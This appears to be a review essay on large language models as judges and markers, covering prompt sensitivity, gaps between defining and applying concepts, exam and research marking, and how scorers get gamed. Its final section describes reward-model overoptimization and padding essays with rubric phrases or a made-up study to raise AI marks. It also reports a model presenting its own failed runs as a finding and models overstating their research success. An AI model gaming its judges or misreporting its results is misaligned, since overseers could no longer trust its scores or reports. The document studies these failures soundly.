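The design with the shoes assumes that a judge has a settled view of what the wording covers. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that many models don't have one. They asked 15 models whether ordinary English speakers would understand an insurance policy to cover the loss in each of 138 imaginary disputes. They worded each question in nine ways. One version asked "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and another asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered.

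A model gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the phrasings contain double negatives that would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings for only five disputes, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of the 138. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the simplest question.

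In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured saying that she was. We can't tell from its answer alone whether GPT-4 overlooked the word "water" or reasoned that a policy against leaks should cover this one.

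Most of the 15 models had little training beyond predicting text, and none was recent. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), leading models' answers depend less on how such questions are framed, though they are still sometimes implausible. The steadier results Nunes and colleagues got from newer models are consistent with this. Anyone testing whether a judge understands a rule's purpose should still ask in several ways, because they could otherwise mistake an effect of the wording for a view about the rule.

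### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking a judge to explain a criterion is a good way to check whether it understands the criterion if the judge is a person, but not if it is a model. The title refers to the story of Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

The argument starts from exams. A teacher can't ask a student to classify every poem as a haiku or not, so the teacher asks a few questions and infers how the student would answer the rest. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one.

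An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example or definition valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for any f in F<sub>h</sub>, if f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have the concept right. But a model may have an interpretation outside F<sub>h</sub>, so it can answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin.

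"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of a concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often they failed on concepts they had defined correctly.

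| Model | Classifying examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| **Overall** | **28%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The paper gives an overall rate of 0.55 for classifying, after doubling the error rate so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves the figures for writing and editing too, although the researchers hadn't doubled those.

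The post's better objection is that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a human comparison group. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, and some are striking. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. But many people who can define a cognitive bias could fail to identify it in a stranger's Reddit post, which was one of the classification tasks.

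Because a single definition might be too easy a test, the researchers simulated keystones that also required some correct classifications. This made only a modest difference to whether a model got all ten further questions right. But that is a demanding standard, since even a judge that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time if its mistakes are independent.

Another test measured how consistent the models were. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, did so in about 2%. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was among the worst at editing.

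The conditional part of the argument is sound. If models can misunderstand in ways people don't, an exam that works for people may not work for models, and whoever relies on the exam has to show that it does. But the study has no human baseline, so it can't show that only models fail in these ways. Either way, a marking model's fluent account of what a criterion is for is poor evidence that it will apply the criterion that way, just as it would be for a student who had memorised the mark scheme.

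Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the benchmark on 2026 models, but related gaps persist. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character knows or believes with questions that require using that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. Accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second kind, and one Llama model scored 99.4% on the first kind but 27.5% on the second. Changes to the procedure recovered part of the loss. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. The gap ranged from 4 to 26 points on the simpler tasks and was large on code. This result is more encouraging for LLM judges, because the models judged answers with 93% to 96% accuracy on some tasks.

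### Bar exam answers with a missing section

None of these studies tests marking. The nearest case is a study of the Thai bar exam, although its researchers were studying disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers using the official regulation and a model answer. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but never named the section of the law that decides the matter, an exception for people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation has no rule for marking such an answer.

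Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the models, 22 marked in or near the generous range, three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner. The standard's purpose supports a generous mark if the candidate understood the exception and only left out its number, and a strict mark if the candidate was right by luck. The researchers didn't vary whether the candidate understood the exception, so we can't tell from the models' leniency whether they considered why lawyers name the section.

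### An experiment on marking

There seems to be no published study that puts a rubric's wording in conflict with its purpose the way the shoe cases do. Such an experiment would take few resources, and the table gives three criteria it could use. The spelling criterion adapts an item from a Korean rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026). That item awards full marks whenever errors stay below 1% of the words.

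| Criterion | Purpose | Meets the wording, defeats the purpose | Fails the wording, serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 1% of words are misspelled" | Readers can tell what the writer means | A 500-word care plan with four errors, each of which makes it impossible to tell which drug the patient needs | A 500-word care plan with six errors such as "recieve" |
| "Answers at least two objections" | The thesis has survived the best case against it | Two objections that nobody would raise | The strongest objection, answered thoroughly |
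| "Uses at least 30 measurements" | The result isn't an accident of which plants the student picked | Thirty measurements of one sunflower, to find the average height in the school garden | One measurement of each of the garden's 12 sunflowers |

For each criterion, the experimenters would also write a piece that satisfies both the wording and the purpose and one that satisfies neither. They would keep the four pieces similar in length and style, then calculate the two effects in the same way as for the shoes. Several teachers should first agree on what each criterion is for, because experts can easily differ, as the Thai examiners did.

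Some of these mismatches are familiar. Teachers have long complained about irrelevant citations and about weak objections that students invent only to refute, so a model could mark the piece with the invented objections correctly by imitating those teachers. Fewer markers will have seen anything like the 12 sunflowers. If a model does well on the familiar mismatches and badly on the unfamiliar ones, that supports the imitation hypothesis.

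The most informative test would change the purpose and keep the work and the criterion the same. Suppose the sunflower exercise is now meant to give students practice in averaging a long list of numbers. Thirty measurements of one plant serve that purpose well, but 12 measurements are too few. A judge that understands the criterion's purpose should reverse its preference between the two reports. Some runs should state the purpose, and others should only describe the course so that the judge has to infer it. A model that reverses its preference only when told the purpose can use a purpose but may not be able to infer one.

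The instructions to the model need as much care as the student work. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses a German marking prompt that tells the model not to interpret beyond the student's text and to choose the more conservative reading in borderline cases. A model that followed this prompt might be right to fail the 12 sunflowers. The experiment should therefore ask separately whether the work meets the criterion as written and what mark it deserves given the criterion's purpose. A good examiner could answer "no" to the first question and still give a high mark. Experienced teachers should mark the same pieces to show how often this happens.

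## Judging mathematical solutions and research

Disagreements about mathematical solutions are easier to settle than disagreements about whether an essay is thoughtful, where there may be no way to find out who is right. Anyone who knows the subject can check a solution line by line and find where it fails. If a teacher and a model judge the solution differently, an observer can then tell whether one of them missed a mistake or whether they weighed the same mistake differently.

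### Exam answers from high schools

*RealMath-Eval*, from June 2026, uses 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Experts scored each answer against a step-by-step marking scheme. Four models then marked the same answers, given the scheme and a reference solution. For comparison, the paper also uses 224 answers to the same problems from other models, most of them small, answering in the role of a high-school student. Experts and the four models marked these answers too.

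In the table, "typical error" is again the square root of the average squared error. The problems in the published examples carry 14 marks.

| Marker | Same mark as the expert (students) | Out by 2 or more (students) | Typical error (students) | Out by 2 or more (model-written) | Typical error (model-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 1.6 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 1.7 | 13% | 1.1 |
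| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 2.3 | 27% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 2.8 | 43% | 2.7 |
| Second human marker, on 50 answers | 82% | 0% | 0.4 | | |

The last row reports a check by a second marker, which the psychology essays lacked. This person worked without seeing the first marks, almost always agreed with them, and never differed by as much as two marks. The marking scheme was therefore clear enough for two people to apply consistently, so vague standards can't explain the models' errors.

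The researchers then looked for the causes of the 64 disagreements in which Gemini 3 Pro was out by two marks or more. In 26 of them, Gemini and the expert differed over how heavily to penalise a mistake. Another 20 concerned gaps in the logic, and 18 skipped steps or unconventional presentation. None came from a valid method that the marking scheme didn't cover.

### An answer worth 5 marks or 10

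One published example uses a sequence with first term t. Each later term is one more than three times the sum of all earlier terms, so a<sub>n+1</sub> = 3S<sub>n</sub> + 1. The student must find the value of t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number.

The student worked out that the second and third terms are 3t + 1 and 12t + 4. If the sequence is geometric, then

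t(12t + 4) = (3t + 1)²,

which gives t = 1 or t = −1/3. The student rejected −1/3 because it makes the second term zero. With t = 1 the sequence begins 1, 4, 16, and the student concluded that the nth term is 4<sup>n−1</sup>.

That is correct, but three terms can't show that a pattern continues. For example, if you add points to a circle one at a time and join every pair with a straight line, the greatest possible number of regions goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31. The missing argument is short. Subtracting a<sub>n</sub> = 3S<sub>n−1</sub> + 1 from a<sub>n+1</sub> = 3S<sub>n</sub> + 1 gives a<sub>n+1</sub> − a<sub>n</sub> = 3a<sub>n</sub>, so every term from the third onwards is four times the one before.

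In the second part, the student had to add up 4<sup>k−1</sup> + k for k from 1 to n. The right answer is (4<sup>n</sup> − 1)/3 + n(n + 1)/2. The student left out the first power of 4 and miscounted the rest, getting (4<sup>n−1</sup> − 1)/3 + n(n + 1)/2 − 1. Trying n = 1 would have exposed the mistake, because the sum is then 2 and the student's formula gives 0.

The expert gave this answer 5 out of 14, and Gemini gave it 10, even though Gemini's comments mention the missing proof and both slips in the sum. Gemini deducted one of the seven marks for the first part and three of the seven for the second. The expert must have deducted at least two marks from the first part, even if the second part earned nothing.

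### Finding a mistake and weighing it

Gemini may not understand what a proof is for, or it may have understood the mistake and not known how many marks this exam deducts for it. The student guessed the general rule from three terms, which a marker who understood the purpose of a proof would hardly treat as a minor flaw. But the problem asked for a value of t, and the student found it. A tutor might give 6 out of 7 for that and explain the missing line.

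The other published examples fit the kinder explanation. In one, a student simplified 2 sin x cos x to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified this as a major error but gave 11 marks out of 14, because the later work followed correctly from the wrong line. The expert gave 2. Gemini's comments used the term "error carried forward", which many exam boards use for awarding marks for sound work after a slip. These examiners didn't follow that convention.

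In another example, a student working on the same kind of sequence assumed that it was geometric with ratio q, set up a correct equation for the sums and then wrote only that solving it gives a = 1. Gemini gave this 7 marks as an efficient alternative method, while the expert gave it 1. The equation does give a = 1, but the student didn't show why. The equation has to hold for every n, so the terms containing q<sup>n</sup> must match, which makes q equal to 4, and the remaining terms then make a equal to 1.

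The difference between a standard and its purpose matters here too. A mathematician writing to a colleague leaves out routine algebra because the colleague can supply it. Students in an exam show their working so that the marker can see whether they can do it, and a marker who fills in the gaps defeats that purpose. Gemini read the exam answers more as a colleague would.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Partial credit was to depend on how far the student had progressed correctly, which suggests that a judge should stop giving credit at the first serious mistake. But the instructions ended with a reminder to focus on "mathematical understanding rather than formatting" and to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better, so a judge could easily mistake a skipped step for a presentation problem.

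The researchers chose these examples, so the examples can't show how often Gemini named a mistake and then penalized it too lightly. The counts of causes don't show it either, because the category for gaps in logic is defined as gaps that the model overlooks, yet it includes the answer about the sequence 1, 4, 16, where Gemini had noticed the gap.

If the judges' only problem was not knowing how many marks the exam deducts for each error, showing them some marked answers should have helped. The researchers gave Gemini and Qwen two marked answers to the same problem, one strong and one weak, and the share of exact matches stayed below 40%. This is some evidence against that explanation, although it is hard to work out from a strong answer and a weak one how much to deduct from a middling one. Telling Gemini to check every step before scoring raised the share of marks that were off by two or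 more from 29% to 35%, so carelessness probably wasn't the main problem.

A cleaner test would have the judge only list the mistakes, then use a fixed rule to turn the list into a mark. If the marks then matched the experts', the judge would have understood the solutions and lacked only the knowledge of how many marks to deduct for each mistake. Researchers could also ask the judge which of two flawed answers is better, one with a sound proof and an arithmetic error or one with the correct result and no proof. The number of marks deducted for a missing proof is a convention that nobody could work out from mathematics alone. But a judge that understands why mathematicians ask for proofs should know that a missing proof is a worse fault than an arithmetic error.

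### Why model-written answers were easier to mark

Three of the four judges did much better on answers by other models. *RealMath-Eval* suggests that students make mistakes that language models find unfamiliar. To measure this, the researchers took passages containing mistakes and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read each one step by step. After each step, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any word or symbol in the step that actually followed:

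LL = max<sub>t</sub> p(t | the work so far), for t in the next step.

The highest value in each passage averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models, so the students' reasoning was harder to predict.

This comparison doesn't show that surprise caused the bad marking, because the two groups of answers also differ in other ways. When the researchers had the students' steps rewritten in textbook style, with the reasoning unchanged, the measure's average fell to 0.06, so it must depend on something besides the reasoning.

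A simpler explanation is that the models' answers skipped fewer steps. The models were told to give clear step-by-step reasoning and all necessary calculations, which students in a hurry don't always do. If the judges go wrong mainly by being too generous about missing steps, they will mark more accurately when few steps are missing. The researchers rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard format, and Gemini was still out by two marks or more on 89% of them. This rules out untidy presentation as the cause, but it doesn't test the effect of missing steps, because none could be added in the rewriting. Filling in those steps and having the experts mark the completed answers again would test this explanation directly.

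### Law exams, where the markers disagree

Students in German law exams also have to reason in steps, stating the rule, defining its terms, applying each term to the facts and drawing the conclusion. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) observe in *BenGER* that fluent writing can hide a failure to apply the terms to the facts, much as a correct answer can hide missing algebra.

Graders can disagree widely about the same work. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within a point of the exam's average.

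Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini mark 45 solutions that three people had each graded without knowing who or what wrote them. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the human ones. On the human-written solutions, two of the six judges they tried passed a statistical test of whether a model could stand in for a single human reviewer.

The models that judged mathematics would have done far worse on such a test, but this doesn't show that models understand law better than algebra. A model can stand in for one reviewer fairly easily when reviewers differ by six points, but hardly at all when they nearly always agree. The mathematics results show the models' errors more clearly because human reviewers disagree much less there.

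### Solving and judging

The poor marking seems stranger given what AI can now solve. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the events, compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess.

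The judges in *RealMath-Eval* are older models, and the new solvers might mark better. But language models could already solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, and these judges still marked solutions to it badly. This counts against the assumption, common among people who use strong models as judges, that a model able to solve a problem can also judge a solution to it.

Producing a proof requires some knowledge of what makes one good, but perhaps not much. In principle, a program could find valid proofs by generating arguments at random and keeping those that a proof checker accepts, with no standard other than the checker's. But there are far too many arguments to try, so a successful solver has to recognise which intermediate results are worth pursuing. This judgment is close to what *The Tasteful Agent* calls taste.

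The ability to solve problems doesn't obviously include the ability to value an incomplete attempt, since a solver has no reason to care whether a failed argument deserves 5 marks or 10. It also doesn't include knowing which of two valid proofs is better. For example, the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. One way to prove this is to check the six possible remainders when the first number is divided by 6, which give the products 0, 6, 24, 60, 120 and 210, all divisible by 6. Another is to note that among three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even.

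A proof checker would accept both proofs, but a reader of the second can see why the result is true and extend it to four consecutive numbers. These include a multiple of 4, another even number and a multiple of 3, so their product is divisible by 24. A reader of the first proof would have to start again and check 24 remainders.

### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat solving them as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

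The medallists explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for a new idea to study, because the problem had resisted everyone until somebody had one. Other mathematicians then simplified the solution and connected it with earlier work, until it could appear in a textbook. If a machine can produce the solution without anyone going through this process, then the solution, like Page's proxies, can be present without the thing it was taken to indicate.

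Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason for mathematicians to share explanations as well as answers with the people who need them, which is that people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to ask.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the "Severe Misalignment" declaration will age badly. What mathematicians count as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects people to interpret AI's proofs collectively too.

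That answers the worry that nobody will ever understand these proofs, but not the medallists' concern about who will develop the ideas. They fear that ideas conceived by AI will never come fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to work on them, and those mathematicians will have more to do if results arrive faster.

This evidence doesn't show whether a model can tell an illuminating proof from an opaque one. The medallists object to what companies reward, and a model trained to get solutions accepted might still have learned the difference from books and lectures in which mathematicians explain it. Researchers could test this with pairs like the two proofs about 6. They would ask the model which proof helps a reader more, then give each proof to a different group of students and ask them about four consecutive numbers. The students' success would measure insight without relying on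 anyone's opinion of the proofs.

### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Research outside mathematics can seldom be checked line by line, so judging it depends more on knowing what a result means. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

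The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

The arithmetic may have been correct, but the measurement didn't answer the question it was supposed to answer, because a model that was cut off might still have been able to solve the problem. A referee who understood the experiment's purpose would ask about the limit before reading further. Experienced researchers make this kind of mistake too, and one case doesn't show how common it is among models.

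In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

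The last result is the most relevant to LLM judges, and it has more than one possible explanation. A model might favour text that resembles its own, regardless of quality. Or it might apply a mistaken standard of quality, which would harm both its work and its judgments. In the October round, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graph too crowded with information to read easily, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. If a model judges graphs by how much they show, it will draw the crowded version and prefer it, even if a person drew both graphs. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by having a person draw a crowded graph and testing whether the model still prefers it to a simple one.

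Epoch's staff set the standard and graded the work by hand, so part of the gap may reflect house style, particularly in graphics. But house style can't explain GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the runs that returned no answer.

The same organisation found that models can misjudge how far their research has succeeded. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

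### Refereeing and the value of a question

A journal referee has to decide whether a study supports its conclusions and whether those conclusions matter. Models may be better at the first judgment than the second. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

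One would expect this if models learn most easily the standards that people write down. Textbooks explain at length how to rule out a rival cause, but the value of a question depends on what other researchers will be able to do with the answer. The result isn't settled, though. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses according to which AI already has better taste in experiments than human experts do.

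Planting flaws in papers is a good way to test whether a model can referee a study's reasoning, provided that the experimenters also test it on the original papers. If a model reports a serious flaw in 90 out of 100 altered papers but also in 80 of the originals, the planted flaws added only 10 reports. The model should also have to name the flaw, which GPT-4 seldom did with the shuffled essays. Collins's fictional LIGO discovery would make a good test paper.

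A more demanding test would keep the study the same and change only the conclusion drawn from it. A film of one crow bending a wire into a hook shows that a crow can make a hook, but it is far too little evidence that most crows can. A referee who applies a rule about sample size will object to both conclusions, while one who understands why sample size matters will object only to the second.

Testing whether a model can predict a paper's later value is harder. If the paper is old enough for its influence to be clear, the model may have read about that influence in training. If it is new, the experimenters may have to wait years for the answer. Citations are also only a proxy for value, and they rise with an author's fame and the size of the field. Some areas, such as machine learning, allow a quicker test. Researchers can describe several proposed techniques to the model, ask it to predict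 which will work best, and then try them all. This would measure how well the model predicts performance, but a technique that performs worse today may still contain the idea that others build on.

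## Attempts to earn high scores without good work

A student who knows that a program will mark her essay has a reason to do whatever raises the mark, whether or not it improves the writing. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because rewarding a model for high scores from a judge reinforces whatever earns those scores, including behavior that the judge scores highly by mistake. A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can therefore be inaccurate on work that has been optimized for its scores.

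### Sampling and selection

In this invented case, a program writes many drafts of an essay and a judge picks the winner. One draft in 100 rambles for thousands of words and has a quality of 1. The quality of every other draft is a whole number from 1 to 6, each equally likely. The judge's score is the draft's quality plus a length bonus, which is 10 for the rambling drafts and 0 for the rest.

The judge would look accurate to someone who tested it on randomly chosen drafts. Its score equals the draft's quality 99% of the time, and score and quality correlate at 0.85 across all drafts. Someone who read 50 random drafts would have a 61% chance of seeing no rambling ones. The table shows what happens when the judge instead picks the highest-scoring draft.

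| Drafts to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 drafts works well because there is usually no rambling draft among them, so the best one is chosen. A set of 1,000 drafts almost certainly includes a rambling one, which always gets the highest score. As the number of drafts grows, the score of the chosen draft keeps rising while its quality falls to the lowest possible value.

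This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't hold for every flawed measure. If the length bonus were only half a point, it could never lift a worse draft above a better one, so picking the highest scorer would do no harm. The damage depends on whether something else can raise the score more than good writing can.

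Early essay-marking programs could be tricked into giving bad work high scores. No More Marking recounts that in 2001, researchers fooled a popular program by repeating a paragraph 37 times. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, an article based on a podcast interview, Christodoulou says she would prefer a model that agreed with people 80% of the time and ignored length to one that agreed 95% of the time because it marked on length. The second model would get much worse as soon as people worked out that it marked on length.

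### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeatedly fooled essay-marking programs. The programs' makers replied that an expert writer might manage it but an ordinary student couldn't. So Perelman tried "something less intelligent than any student, another computer", as Curmudgucation's *ChatGPT vs. BABEL* quotes him. In 2014, he and three colleagues built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given up to three keywords, it returns a grammatical but meaningless essay.

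Given the word "privacy", the essay generator BABEL wrote that "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to the education policy centre NEPC, one marking product gave the essay 5.4 out of 6. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that e-rater, the ETS program, consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 out of 6. ETS used e-rater on essays for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools require.

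In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman says he wanted to show that students could get a high score by inserting the right proxies into any paper, however incoherent. ETS researchers responded in 2018 with an automatic warning for e-rater. The warning may protect an exam from the BABEL generator, but it doesn't change the scoring, and a different generator might not trigger it.

Neural networks that learned from marked essays did somewhat better but didn't solve the problem. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) describes a BABEL essay that got 22 out of 30 from one network and 18 from another. The second network lowered its score for obscure words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and raised it for common ones such as "celebration", although people often assume that such programs reward obscure words. The network's weakness was that it didn't check whether the words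 made sense together.

Language models sometimes notice nonsense. The blogger behind Curmudgucation gave the free version of ChatGPT some old nonsense text from BABEL and asked for an evaluation. ChatGPT objected that "expedited" doesn't fit a sentence about warfare, pointed out that the brain doesn't receive neutrinos, and called one passage "semantically unstable". It also praised a paragraph's philosophical ambition and rewrote the text as sensible prose, guessing at what the writer had meant. The blogger concludes that ChatGPT can't tell human expression from an imitation of it.

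That is too harsh, because ChatGPT identified the fault that the earlier scorers missed, and a kind teacher might also look for ambition in a muddled paragraph. But a teacher would probably have asked the student what was going on. The blogger didn't ask for marks, so we can't compare the result with the 5.4.

Padding an essay that does make sense seems to work better. For Wondering About AI's *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades essays*, a parent had four OpenAI models mark a mediocre school essay 20 times each. The models then marked a version with added words such as "ergo", phrases from the rubric and a made-up Stanford study. Three of the models gave this version 10 out of 10, and the fourth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, raised its mark by more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric widened the gap, because it lowered the mark for the original essay, in one comparison from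 8.40 to 6.15, but not for the embellished one.

The test used only one essay, and no teacher marked either version. A teacher who didn't look up the Stanford study might also have given credit for it. The rubric phrases are stronger evidence, because calling an essay well organised doesn't improve its organisation.

### Optimising against a reward model

When developers train a language model on human approval, they often use a reward model in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the search for high rewards goes too far. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected answers with high proxy scores and scored them with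 the gold model.

The experiments used two methods to select answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, the researchers needed a measure of how far selection had moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

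KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain over an average unselected answer. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly further selection reduces the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

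Larger reward models were harder to exploit, as were those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why quality falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, that both follow bell curves, and that the noise averages zero. Among answers whose proxy score is s points above average, the expected quality is above average by

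s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average in quality. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so noise alone can't explain a fall in quality as scores rise.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep favouring length far beyond the point where it helps. In related experiments, the researchers had seen language models give very long answers when short ones would have been better. The imitation hypothesis predicts the same pattern.

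The researchers acknowledge that the experiment has an important limit because its gold standard was itself a model of human preferences. The curves show how far a proxy can drift from whoever supplied the labels, but not whether the labels were right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives an example from a dataset meant to supply the correct verdicts. In response to a yes-or-no question, the dataset gave the correct answer, "no", a score of 2 and a long jumble of unrelated questions a 4, so a reward model that learned such labels perfectly would still train a language model to ramble.

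Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, and they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, and found that it described the rise and fall in quality well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the only thing such training exploits.

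### Full marks for an empty proof

Language models that grade reasoning sometimes accept answers that contain none. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 by comparing each one with reference solutions. When some of the write-ups were empty, one judge gave them 7 out of 7 on all five attempts and praised the proof as complete, while the other two gave them 0.

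Nobody was trying to fool this judge, yet it praised the completeness of a proof that wasn't there. It may have mistaken the reference solution for the student's answer, which would be a failure to keep track of what it was marking, not a mistaken idea of what makes a proof good. Block's machine, which only looks up stored replies, would produce the same kind of comment if its programmers had stored the wrong one for a blank page.

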